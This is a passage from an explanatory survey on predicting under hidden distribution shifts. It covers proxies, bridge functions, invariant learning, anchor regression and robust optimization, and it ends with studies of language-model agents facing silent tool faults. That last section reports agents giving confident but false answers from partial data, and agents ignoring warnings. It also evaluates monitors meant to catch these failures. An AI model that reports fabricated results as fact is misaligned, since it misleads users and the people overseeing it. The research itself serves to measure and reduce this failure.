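Now suppose the factory keeps the supplier's invoices, and a certain code appears on the invoices for 90% of machines on b and 10% of machines on a. The code is a proxy, a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden one. If q is the share of machines on b,

share of machines with the code = 0.1 × (1 − q) + 0.9 × q = 0.1 + 0.8q

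Before the switch the code appears for 18% of machines. Afterwards it appears for 74%, so q = (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 80%. The adjustment formula then restores the correct risks of 8.4% and 34%, before a single machine has failed. (The factory could also give the model the code as an extra input, though that alone would correct only part of the error.)

The estimate is more accurate when the code's frequency differs more between the two lubricants. With 1,000 machines, chance typically shifts the observed 74% by about 1.4 percentage points. Dividing by 0.8 gives an error of 1.7 points in b's share, which changes the predicted risk at a high reading by only half a point. If the code appeared for 55% of machines on b and 45% of those on a, the factory would divide by 0.1 instead. Its estimate of b's share would then typically be off by 16 points, and it would need about 80 times as many machines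 to match the original code's accuracy.

### When nobody ever recorded the hidden variable

So far the factory has needed one year in which somebody tested the lubricant. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show that under certain assumptions it could do without. Suppose that cleaners also note oil stains, which they find under 80% of machines on b and 20% of machines on a, and that among machines on the same lubricant, stains and invoice codes are unrelated. For 10,000 machines with a high reading, the training data would on average contain these counts:

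| | With the code | Without the code |
|---|---|---|
| Stain | 900 machines, 306 failures | 1,700 machines, 194 failures |
| No stain | 900 machines, 144 failures | 6,500 machines, 656 failures |

We can pick a trial failure rate and, in each cell, subtract that percentage of the machines from the number of failures. At a trial rate of 10%, this leaves 216 with the code and 24 without it in the top row, and 54 and 6 in the bottom row. Machines on lubricant a fail at exactly 10%, so they cancel out and the remainders come only from machines on b, which is why the code accounts for 90% of the remainder in both rows. The only other trial rate that makes the rows match is 40%, where b cancels out and the code accounts for 10% of the remainder. We can therefore work out both failure rates, and how often the code goes with each lubricant, from the counts, although nobody recorded the lubricant.

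The general method does the same with matrices. Matrix A holds the joint probabilities of the inputs and the proxy, and matrix B holds the probabilities of the same combinations together with the outcome. The eigenvalues of A⁻¹B are the outcome rates in the hidden groups, and its eigenvectors give the distribution of the proxy in each group. The method cannot identify which group corresponds to lubricant a and which to b, but this does not matter because the adjustment formula sums over all the groups.

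After the switch, the share of machines with a stain rises from 26% to 68%, which again gives b = 80%. So the factory needs the invoice code only in its training data.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call a variable like the sensor reading a concept. It lies between the other inputs and the outcome, so within a hidden group, those inputs add no information about the outcome once the concept is known. In their hospital example, the inputs are raw records such as temperatures and blood cultures, and the concept is a doctor's summary of whether an infection is present and how far it has spread. The hidden variable is the patient's income, and the proxy is the region where the patient lives.

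The method needs all of the following to hold:

| Assumption | In the factory |
|---|---|
| Only the shares of the hidden groups change | Each lubricant keeps its failure rates and its rates of stains and codes |
| The proxy depends only on the hidden variable | Among machines on the same lubricant, the code is unrelated to stains, readings and failures |
| The concept carries the inputs' whole effect on the outcome within each group | Among machines with the same lubricant and reading, those with stains fail as often as those without |
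| The hidden variable has no more values than the proxy or the inputs | A yes-or-no code and a yes-or-no stain can separate two lubricants but not three |
| Every group in the target also occurs in the source | The supplier does not introduce a new lubricant |
| The groups differ in their inputs, proxies and outcomes | The two lubricants leave different traces and have different failure rates |

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are typically untestable because nobody observes U. An earlier version of the work, *Adapting to Shifts in Latent Confounders using Observed Concepts and Proxies* (Kusner, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2022), shows that the decomposition also works when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms.

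In simulations, one hidden group grew from 10% of cases to 90%, and the proxy was noisy. For high-dimensional data, the researchers replaced the matrix calculation with a neural network built around the assumed causal graph.

| Method | AUC in the target |
|---|---|
| Model from the source, unchanged | 0.686 |
| Corrected for covariate shift | 0.327 |
| Corrected for label shift, using the true outcome frequencies | 0.685 |
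| Neural network with proxy and concept | 0.813 |
| Adjustment formula with the hidden variable known | 0.917 |
| Model trained on labelled target data | 0.919 |

The formula works almost perfectly when U is known, so nearly all of the remaining loss comes from having to infer the groups. The network recovered a little over half of the lost AUC, while a version without the causal structure recovered none. The matrix method for continuous data helped when the proxy was fairly clean, but it did worse than the unchanged model when the proxy was noisy. The researchers designed these simulations so that an ordinary model would fail, and they did not test the method on real data.

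### Predicting without recovering the groups

Identifying the hidden groups is the hard part, and it may be unnecessary. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to make predictions using the proxy without first identifying the groups.

Suppose the factory has no record of lubricants or stains, but a sister factory uses the same supplier and has half of its machines on b. Among machines with a high reading, the two factories observe:

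| | Share with the code | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| First factory, before the switch | 18% | 13% |
| Sister factory | 50% | 25% |

Both columns are averages over the same two lubricants in the same proportions, so the failure rate must be a straight-line function of the code's share. The line through these two points is

failure rate = 6.25% + 0.375 × share with the code

After the switch, the code's share is 74% and the line gives a risk of 34%, which is correct. The factory never finds out how many machines run on b or how often each lubricant carries the code.

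Tsai and colleagues call the general version a bridge function, h. It assigns a number to each combination of proxy and inputs so that

Q(Y | x) = Σ_w h(w, x) Q(w | x)

where w runs over the values of the proxy and the left-hand side is the chance of failure. In the factory, h is 43.75% with the code and 6.25% without it. These are not the failure rates of machines with and without the code, which were 25% and about 10% in the training year. They are the numbers that give the right average for any mixture of the two lubricants.

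This approach requires the factory to keep collecting the proxy in the target. It also requires at least as many sources as the hidden variable has values, so three lubricants would require three factories with different mixtures. A second version of the method needs only one source if the concept is available in both source and target. That version also allows a continuous hidden variable, such as the quality of a lubricant, which no finite number of sources can fully determine in general.

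In simulations with three sources, the results depended on how far the target lay from them. The table gives AUCs.

| Share of one hidden group in the sources | Share in the target | Ordinary model on pooled data | Bridge function | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 30% | 90% | 0.803 | 0.885 | 0.943 |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 90% | 0.894 | 0.932 | 0.943 |
| 70%, 80%, 90% | 40% | 0.848 | 0.857 | 0.888 |

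The bridge function recovered 59%, 77% and 22% of the gap between the pooled model and the model trained on the target.

Tsai and colleagues also tried both versions on chest X-rays, where the task was to predict whether the radiologist had found nothing abnormal. They resampled the patients so that the link between sex and a normal result differed between source and target. The patient's age served as the proxy and the radiologist's report as the concept. The version with the concept recovered much of the lost performance, but the version with several sources did not, and it failed to beat methods that used no information from the target. It had only two sources of 250 X-rays each, with hidden shares of 10% and 20%, and the researchers suspect that the sources were too few or too alike.

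In the factory example, the straight line predicts less accurately when the sources are similar. If the two factories had 10% and 20% of their machines on b, the code's shares would be 18% and 26%, and the line would have to extend from there to 74%. With 250 machines from each factory, the prediction of 34% would have a typical error of about 21 percentage points. If the factories had 10% and 50% of their machines on b, the error would be about 5 points.

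### One proxy and a team of specialists

*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) drops the concept and uses the proxy only in training. A neural network first learns to predict the proxy from the inputs through a small number of hidden groups. This gives an estimate of P(u | x), the probability that a case with inputs x belongs to group u. The method then trains a specialist predictor for each group and averages the specialists' predictions, weighted by these probabilities. In the target, it estimates the new group shares from unlabelled inputs and reweights the specialists with the adjustment formula.

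A single proxy does not normally make the groups identifiable, because many different groupings would predict it equally well. Prashant and colleagues therefore assume that each group has some inputs that almost give it away. If every group reaches a probability of at least η at some x, with η above one half, the error in the estimated chances is at most a constant times

(1 − η) / (2η − 1)

This ratio is 0.01 when η is 99% and 0.13 when η is 90%. At 60% it is 2, which is useless as a limit because an error in a probability can't exceed 1. The factory's readings don't meet the condition, because the chance that a machine runs on b is 10% whichever reading it gives.

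Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 100% as the number of informative inputs grows. That is reasonable, but a hidden change does little harm when the inputs reveal the hidden variable. The method should be most useful when some cases clearly belong to one group and many others are ambiguous.

They tested it on US census data. In the first three tasks below, one hidden group grew from 5% of people in training to 95% in the test. The other two tasks had no proxy, so the method used three training sets with different mixtures of states instead.

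| Task | Hidden variable | Proxy | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | Public insurance, independent living | 67.0% | 70.9% |
| Public health insurance | Above or below average age | Artificial, correct for 80% of people | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| Commute over 20 minutes | California or New York | Artificial, correct for 95% of people | 55.2% | 65.8% |
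| Income | State | None | 80.5% | 88.3% |
| Same address a year ago | State | None | 75.5% | 75.8% |

The gains range from 0.3 to 10.6 percentage points. The task with the most accurate proxy had the largest gain, but the tasks differ in many other ways, so the proxy's accuracy alone may not explain it. Only the employment task used a real proxy. For the income task, the researchers chose Puerto Rico and South Dakota because models trained on California data did especially badly there, so that gain is probably larger than a typical user would see.

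The specialists also beat the bridge function on every task where both ran, but the comparison was unequal. The bridge function needs both a proxy and several sources, and Prashant and colleagues substituted random noise for whichever was missing. They also trained it on only 5,000 cases per task, because its memory use grows with the amount of data.

| Method | Needed in the source, besides inputs and outcomes | Needed in the target |
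|---|---|---|
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Proxy and concept | Inputs |
| Tsai and colleagues, with a concept | Proxy and concept | Inputs, proxy and concept |
| Tsai and colleagues, with several sources | Proxy, in every source | Inputs and proxy |
| Prashant and colleagues | Proxy, or unlabelled inputs from further sources | Inputs |

### Proxies that cannot tell some values apart

All three approaches assume that the proxy distinguishes every hidden value, but real proxies are often coarser. Lubricant b and a third lubricant, c, might share an invoice code, for example. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* groups the hidden values that a proxy cannot separate. It proves that the correct prediction can still be identifiable if the sources mix these groups in sufficiently different ways. The proof also requires that differences that matter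 to the outcome occur between groups rather than within them. If c failed twice as often as b and the supplier replaced one with the other, the code would not reveal the change.

The paper also treats proxies as something to buy, such as an expert's opinion, and asks for them where the estimated relationship between inputs and proxy is most uncertain. Unlike the earlier methods, it uses a few labelled outcomes from the target. One simulation with a deliberately imperfect proxy compared it with the others at five sizes of shift. These are the mean squared errors for three of them:

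| Method | Smallest shift | Middle | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few target outcomes, no proxy | 0.007 | 0.058 | 0.279 |
| Tsai and colleagues | 0.011 | 0.073 | 0.411 |
| Prashant and colleagues | 0.010 | 0.101 | 0.473 |
| New method | 0.005 | 0.047 | 0.222 |
| Access to all the target data | 0.004 | 0.034 | 0.110 |

Every method's error grows with the shift, even that of the method with all the target data, so the task itself becomes harder. Surprisingly, having a few outcomes from the target helped more than using either of the older proxy methods. But on tests that used images and census records, the method of Tsai and colleagues did better than a few target outcomes at every size of shift. Even in those tests, the researchers generated the hidden variable, the proxy and the outcome artificially. It is still unknown how often proxies of this quality exist in practice.

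### Where the correction goes wrong

The factory's calculation can be wrong without any sign of trouble. Suppose the supplier moves 80% of the machines to a new lubricant that fails 70% of the time at a high reading, and the invoice code appears for half of those machines. The code then appears for 42% of all machines, so the factory concludes that 40% of its machines run on b. It predicts a risk of 22% at a high reading, but the true risk is 58%, which no choice of weights for a and b could produce.

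The link between the proxy and the hidden variable can also change. If the supplier's new billing software prints the code for 30% of machines on lubricant a instead of 10%, the code's share rises from 18% to 36% even though the lubricants have not changed. The factory infers that b has spread to 32.5% of machines and raises its prediction at a high reading from 13%, which was correct, to about 20%. This crosses the 15% threshold, so the factory starts inspecting 500 machines and loses the equivalent of 10 failures a year compared with leaving the model alone. The interest rate on subprime mortgages lost its value as a proxy in a similar way.

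Some of these errors can be detected because they produce impossible estimates. If the code appeared for every machine, the formula would put b's share at 112.5%. A second proxy with a different origin is a better check. After the change of billing software, the cleaners would still find stains under 26% of machines, which implies that b's share is still 10%. The factory would then know that one of its proxies had changed, because this estimate would disagree with the one from the code.

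Adding more proxies for the lubricant doesn't help if the lubricant itself gets worse. If a bad batch raised b's failure rate at a high reading from 40% to 60%, the factory would correctly estimate b's share as 80% from either the codes or the stains. But it would keep predicting a 34% risk when the true risk was 50%, and would discover the error only from the failures.

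## Training a model in advance to withstand hidden changes

Every correction described so far requires data from the target, such as outcomes, new inputs or a proxy. A developer without any of these can only try to train the model in advance to cope with changes.

Invariant learning uses training data from several environments and looks for relationships that are the same in all of them. For example, machines with worn bearings may fail more often in every factory. Machines with red tags may fail more often in one factory, where staff tag the troublesome ones, but not in another, where a red tag marks a recent delivery. A model that relies on bearing wear and ignores the tags should still work in a third factory.

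Causal theory gives this hope a precise form, which Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out before testing it. Suppose the inputs include every direct cause of the outcome, and the process that turns those causes into the outcome never changes. Then the model f_c that describes this process has the lowest possible worst-case error:

max_Q error(f_c) = min_f max_Q error(f)

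Here Q ranges over all the targets that someone could create by changing the inputs by any amount. A developer who doesn't know the causes has to find the stable relationships from data, which requires further assumptions. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives two. The first is that some relationship holds in every environment, and the second is that the training environments are related to all the others in a way that reveals it. The number of environments needed depends heavily on the form of the second assumption.

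### Four training objectives

Let Rₑ(f) be the average error of model f in environment e. Four common training methods differ in what they minimise:

| Method | Quantity to minimise | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM) | Σₑ Rₑ(f), if all environments are equally large | Low error overall |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | Σₑ Rₑ(f ∘ φ), where f must be the best predictor from the features φ(X) in every environment | Features that have the same meaning everywhere |
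| Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) | Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β × variance of the Rₑ(f) | Similar error everywhere |
| Worst-group training (Group DRO) | maxₑ Rₑ(f) | Low error in the worst environment |

### Two plants and an unrecorded additive

A hidden variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome can defeat all four methods. Suppose a company wants to predict the yearly repair cost of its machines from their temperature. Its two plants put an additive in the oil that makes machines run hotter but reduces wear, and nobody records the dose. The true relationship, with invented figures, is

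cost = $600 + $10 × temperature − $300 × litres of additive

| | Cool plant | Hot plant |
|---|---|---|
| Additive per machine | 1 litre | 3 litres |
| Average temperature | 60 degrees | 80 degrees |
| Average repair cost | $900 | $500 |
| Extra cost of a machine that is 10 degrees hotter than another in the same plant | $100 | $100 |

Cost rises with temperature within each plant, but the hot plant has lower costs. If temperatures within each plant have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, cost falls by $50 for every 10 degrees in a regression on the pooled data. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

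V-REx and worst-group training produce the same falling line, because it is equally wrong in both plants. IRM cannot find a useful relationship, because a machine at 70 degrees costs $1,000 a year in the cool plant and $400 in the hot one, so no prediction from temperature alone is the best in both. The relationship between temperature and cost is stable only for a given dose of additive, and the dose is not one of the model's inputs.

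Reddy and colleagues found the same reversal in the simulation that the first section mentioned, and IRM, V-REx and worst-group training did not avoid it. A linear regression did recover the rising relationship when they gave it summary statistics of the inputs in each environment, such as their mean and standard deviation. In the example, adding each plant's average temperature as an input gives

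cost = $2,100 + $10 × temperature − $30 × plant's average temperature

The average temperature is a proxy for the dose. A new plant that uses 4 litres would have an average temperature of 90 degrees and an average cost of $300, and the formula would predict both the average cost and the slope correctly. But if a new plant used 1 litre and reached 90 degrees because of a hot climate, its average cost would be $1,200 and the formula would still predict $300. The method would not help in the lubricant example, where the average reading stays the same.

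Other recorded variables that depend on the hidden one, called proxies, can help more. In another simulation, Reddy and colleagues trained on environments where the hidden variable averaged −2 and 2, and tested on environments where it averaged 0 and 4. The error fell steadily as they added noisy proxies, up to 20.

### Splitting predictive information into parts

Reddy and colleagues explain these results with information theory. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and I(A; B | C) measures the same thing among cases with the same C. Let φ be the features that a model computes from its inputs, Ŷ its prediction and E the environment. They show that

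I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ) + ½ [ I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ) ]

| Term | Name in the paper | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| I(φ; Y \| E) | Conditional informativeness | Information in the features about the outcome within an environment |
| I(φ; Y \| Ŷ) | Residual | Information about the outcome that is in the features but missing from the prediction |
| I(φ; E) | Feature shift | How much the features differ between environments |
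| I(φ; E \| Y) | Variation | The same, among cases with the same outcome |
| I(Y; E) | Label shift | How much the outcomes differ between environments |
| I(Y; E \| φ) | Concept shift | The same, among cases with the same features |

They then consider a hidden variable that affects both X and Y, where either X affects Y or Y affects X. They argue that in both cases everything in the square brackets cancels out, leaving only the first two terms. A model should therefore learn as much as it can about the outcome within each environment, even if the relationships differ between environments. IRM instead favours features with low variation. In the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Reddy and colleagues say they prove that generalization requires environment-specific relationships.

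The long formula is correct, but the short one does not hold in general. By the definition of mutual information,

I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y) = I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ)

For the case where X affects Y, the proof uses one inequality that prevents the left side from being positive and another that prevents the right side from being negative. The two sides can therefore be equal only if both are zero, which the causal graph does not guarantee. Suppose every machine in one plant runs hot and fails, while every machine in an equally large second plant runs cool and survives. Temperature then predicts failure perfectly and provides one bit of information. Within each plant, all the machines are alike, so temperature provides no information. The short formula therefore gives zero, while the long formula correctly gives one.

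In Reddy and colleagues' experiments, the terms in the brackets often nearly cancelled out, so the short formula may be a reasonable approximation for those datasets. The example of the two plants also supports their practical advice. But a developer who has learned a separate relationship for each environment still needs some evidence of which one applies in a new environment. Prashant and colleagues' specialist predictors, described in the previous section, get that evidence from the inputs.

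### All inputs or only the causes?

If causal relationships are the stable ones, a model that uses only causes of the outcome should do well in new environments. Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 tasks with data on subjects such as health, employment and voting. They used published research to classify the inputs of each task. For diabetes, they classed education and past smoking as causes, and high blood pressure and high cholesterol as effects. They classed diet and exercise as "arguably causal", because these affect the risk of diabetes but people also change them after a diagnosis.

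In all 16 tasks, the models that used every input were more accurate than those that used only causes, in both familiar and new environments. Their accuracy also fell no more in new environments than that of the causes-only models. Giving the causes-only models inputs that are effects of the outcome improved their accuracy in new environments. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data did no better than the researchers' own selection of causes.

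Part of the explanation is that the causal models had much less information. For predicting deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt counted only five of 7,491 inputs as causes. They conclude that data of this kind are unlikely to meet the theory's assumptions, but they do not dispute the theory itself.

Reddy and colleagues used the same groups of inputs to compare training methods on datasets from the benchmark of Gardner and colleagues. The table shows average accuracy over five random settings of each method.

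| Method | New environments, causes only | New environments, all inputs | Familiar environments, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 69.9% | 77.0% | 85.2% |
| Neural network, pooled training | 69.7% | 73.3% | 83.6% |
| Worst-group training | 69.6% | 72.3% | 78.4% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 64.9% | 71.2% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.1% | 59.7% |

All five methods did better when given all the inputs, and the two that ignore environments did best. Random settings can disadvantage methods that are hard to tune, so the researchers also tuned three of the five methods on five datasets. After tuning, the ordinary neural network averaged 80.9% in new environments, worst-group training 79.6% and IRM 65.5%. On three of the five datasets, worst-group training came within 0.6 points of the ordinary network or slightly beat it.

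IRM's low score may be due more to the difficulty of training it than to invariance itself. On three datasets, its accuracy was the same to two decimal places in all five runs, which suggests that it predicted the more common outcome for everyone. On the diabetes data, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 32 points across runs.

According to Reddy and colleagues, using all inputs has an advantage because inputs that do not cause the outcome can still be proxies for hidden variables. For example, when Liu and colleagues added language information to their Californian income model, its accuracy rose from 71.4% to 79.7% in Puerto Rico and hardly changed in California.

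The direct evidence for hidden variables in the benchmark is weaker. Reddy and colleagues measured the four kinds of shift in eight datasets and took these shifts as a sign of hidden confounding. But their estimates of concept shift for seven of the datasets, about 1.9 to 2.1, cannot be right, because a yes-or-no outcome can carry at most one bit of information. The researchers' list of possible hidden variables, such as local economic conditions, came from GPT-4o.

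Tree ensembles like XGBoost use boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. In *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue that these ensembles do so well because boosting implicitly sorts the data into stable environments and learns to predict well within each one, even though nobody has labelled the environments.

### When invariance wins

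The comparison by Nastl and Hardt may have been a poor test of invariance. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three datasets in which the causal models did especially badly. Many of the supposed causes, such as place of birth and race in the income data, had the least stable relationships with the outcome. Many of the other inputs had stable relationships, so leaving them out could only do harm. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the inputs were in the wrong groups or hidden variables were distorting the causal relationships.

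They also simulated a case in which the causal model wins:

y = a x + s (b · r) + noise

Here x is the cause, r stands for the other inputs and s controls how those inputs relate to the outcome. In training, s was 1. The full model, which uses all the inputs, did better when s stayed at 1 in the test, but the causal model, which uses only x, did better when s became −1. If x and r are unrelated, the extra error is proportional to (1 − s)² for the full model and to s² for the causal model, with the same constant. The causal model therefore has the smaller error only when s is below one half, meaning the relationship has lost more than half of its original strength.

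Invariance also matters when someone plans to change an input. If the company cools a machine by 10 degrees and leaves the additive alone, it saves $100 a year. The pooled model predicts that costs will rise by $50, and more data from the same two plants would not correct this error.

### Anchor regression

Full protection against arbitrary changes is often too cautious, and ordinary regression offers none. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a compromise. It uses an anchor A, a recorded variable that comes from outside the system and makes the data vary, such as the plant or the period. The method splits the model's errors into a part that the anchor can explain with a linear formula and a part that it cannot. It then chooses the coefficients b that minimise

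average of (unexplained part)² + γ × average of (explained part)²

In the company's case, with the plant as the anchor, the explained part is the average error in each plant. When γ is 0, the method uses only differences between machines in the same plant. When γ is 1, it is ordinary regression on the pooled data. As γ grows without limit, it approaches instrumental-variables regression, a standard method in economics, which here makes the average error zero in both plants.

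*Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) explains that, for a linear system, anchor regression with a given γ minimises the worst-case error over all shifts whose average square is up to γ times as large as in training. The two plants' doses are each 1 litre from the average of 2 litres, so γ = 4 covers doses up to 2 litres from that average. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for new plants, ignoring all other causes of repair costs.

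| Strength γ | Predicted change per 10 degrees | Error at 2 litres | At 3 litres | At 4 litres | At 6 litres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$100 | $0 | $300 | $600 | $1,200 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | −$50 | $150 | $212 | $335 | $618 |
| 4 | −$140 | $240 | $247 | $268 | $339 |
| Unlimited | −$200 | $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 |

A larger γ makes the error depend less on the dose, but increases the error for plants with doses near the average. If the company chooses γ = 4 and every new plant uses 3 litres, its typical error is $247 instead of $212. The training data cannot show how far future doses will shift, so the company has to use its own judgement to choose γ.

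The slope of −$200 is stable, but the causal effect of heat is +$100. With unlimited γ, the method finds the causal effect only if the anchor affects the outcome solely through the inputs. Here the plants also differ in the additive, which affects costs directly. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) points out that the method allows anchors to affect hidden variables, but that the data then no longer determine the causal effect.

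*Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions* (2022) uses changes in solar and volcanic activity as anchors so that its method of attributing climate change stays reliable when these influences are stronger than in the training data.

### Using proxies for the anchor

*Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) extends the method to cases where the anchor itself is hidden and only proxies of it are available. Suppose the company has lost track of which machine was in which plant, but has a logbook with rough measurements of the additive. If the measurement errors vary as much as the doses do, only half of the variation in the logbook comes from the doses, and the extra penalty has half its intended effect. Setting γ to 4 then gives the same protection as a γ of 1 + (4 − 1)/2 = 2.5 would with exact measurements, which covers doses up to about 1.6 litres from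 the average instead of 2. The company cannot tell this from one logbook, but with a second logbook whose errors are independent, it could estimate the noise from how closely the two agree.

With the same paper's method, a developer can also specify the expected mean and spread of a shift. The method then minimises either the average error over such shifts or the worst error within a bounded region around the expected shift. This information can greatly reduce error. If the company knew that its next plant would use exactly 4 litres, it could predict costs with the line $10 × temperature − $600, which has no error in the example. The best protection against unknown doses of up to 4 litres leaves an error of $268.

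### Preparing for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is the general form of this approach. *DRO* (2025), which describes a software library for such methods, gives the objective as

min_f max_{Q ∈ 𝒫} E_Q[ error of f ]

The set 𝒫, called the ambiguity set, contains the training distribution and others near it. Its shape and its size (called the radius) determine which changes the model can withstand.

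Suppose the factory with two lubricants prepares for any change that at most triples the failure risk at each reading. The worst-case risk is then 8.4% at a low reading and 39% at a high one, so under its 15% rule the factory inspects all 500 machines with a high reading. These inspections waste the equivalent of 10 failures a year if the share of lubricant b never changes, but avoid a loss equivalent to 95 failures if it rises to 80%. The caution is therefore worthwhile if the chance of this change in a given year is more than 10/105, or about 10%.

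The results depend heavily on the size of the set. If the factory prepares only for a 10% increase in risk, the worst-case risk at a high reading is 14.3%, so it inspects nothing and gains no protection. If it prepares for a sixfold increase, it inspects all 1,000 machines and loses the equivalent of 71 failures a year as long as nothing changes.

In practice, other choices may matter more than the worst-case set. In the original version of their study, Liu and colleagues found that the performance of DRO methods varied greatly with their settings. In their August 2025 revision, they report that the class of model, such as a neural network or a tree ensemble, and its tuning affected performance more than the form or radius of the set did. They also found that even a small amount of labelled data from the target helped considerably, but a developer who trains entirely in advance has none.

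Every method of this kind also guarantees protection against only a limited range of changes. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) proposes a method that protects against affine combinations of the training environments, which are weighted averages whose weights add up to one but can be negative. If two training factories have 10% and 50% of their machines on lubricant b, weights of −0.75 and 1.75 give a factory with 80%, so the method can cover shares outside the range in the training data. It does not cover a third lubricant, and according to the paper it generally gives no protection against unsuspected events.

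Anchor regression has a similar limit. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) gives the bound on the shifts that anchor regression protects against as γMΣ_AMᵀ, where M describes how the anchors move the inputs and Σ_A how much the anchors varied in training. The bound is zero in any direction in which the anchors never moved the training data, however large γ is. If the company's supplier weakened the additive so that every repair bill rose by $200 while temperatures stayed the same, predictions would on average be $200 further below the true cost at every value of γ.

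## Whether language-model agents notice unannounced changes

A language-model agent works through a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. Unlike the factory's model, which has only the readings its sensors send, an agent can look for more information. Suppose the calendar tool mentioned earlier begins to swap days and months. The tool still reports success, but if the agent looks up the event it has just created, it will find the wrong date.

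An alarm provably cannot detect a change that leaves its inputs the same, but an agent can seek out inputs that the change does affect. The agent can therefore, in principle, detect a hidden change whenever some action available to it gives a different result before and after the change.

Sometimes a few extra queries are enough. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, consider a catalogue that ignores part of a request. For example, an agent asks how many human samples date from 2025, and the catalogue returns the number of human samples from all years. Asking again gives the same wrong number. But in a catalogue that works,

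N(human, 2025) + N(human, not 2025) = N(human)

If there are 300 human samples and the catalogue ignores the year, the left side is 600 and the right side is 300. Dip and colleagues sent plausible but faulty queries to 15 public research services, and 11 of them returned a normal-looking wrong result for at least one query.

To cope with a hidden change, an agent must notice that a result doesn't fit its expectations, diagnose which of its assumptions has failed, and revise its plan. An agent that detects the wrong date in the calendar might still attribute it to its own typing error, or identify the cause but keep writing dates in the old order.

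### Errors are easier to notice than wrong values

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice a fault. The six models were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each with and without extended reasoning. They worked on 24 tasks with simulated services, such as a file system and a travel-booking site. Software between the agent and its tools introduced at most one fault per run. It made a tool time out, removed a tool, renamed a parameter, or silently altered a result, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60%. Another model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, then judged whether the agent's next message treated the result as a problem.

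| What the tool returned | Runs in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The 58.8% in the middle row probably includes some unfounded complaints, since agents made them 26.8% of the time in the last row. If they make them at the same rate when a value is wrong, they caught about (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 44% of the wrong values. The same calculation gives 88% for explicit errors. These figures are based on what agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counts as having missed it.

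The wrong values had little effect on how the tasks ended. Kraishan found that 60.4% of runs with a wrong value ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model, compared with 63.3% for pairs of fault-free runs. The fault happened only once and affected what the agent read, while the service's records stayed correct. But an agent could still pass the wrong value on to its user.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, checked the agents' final answers. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine types of fault. Each task could still be solved by another route. In 2,100 runs assigned a fault, the agents' answers were:

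| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Confident but false |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| All four | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

An honest failure is an answer that reports the data as unavailable or states no result. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but gave more than three times as many false answers.

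The type of fault mattered even more than the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a false answer. One agent read half of the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. When the system denied access to a file, only 15.3% of runs ended in a false answer and 78.1% ended in an honest failure. To test whether the content of the result caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues introduced faults at the same point in the same tasks and varied only the result returned. Partial data led to false answers in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% for an explicit denial.

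They then added a monitor, in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, advised the agent after errors, and a set of mostly automatic checks compared the final answer with the tools' outputs. False answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. But with partial data, false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Partial data usually caused no errors, so the stronger model usually gave no advice. The final checks did not help much either, because a total computed from half the rows matches the half that the agent received. Detecting the fault would have required new information, such as a separate count of the rows.

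### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

Better evidence does not always change an agent's answer. Dip and colleagues gave seven open models, including Llama-4-Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, counting tasks on a catalogue whose faults recurred on every call. They used the extra queries described above to check each count, and varied what happened when a count failed the check.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers in runs with a fault |
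|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% |
| Warn the agent and allow the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withhold the number | 1.7% |

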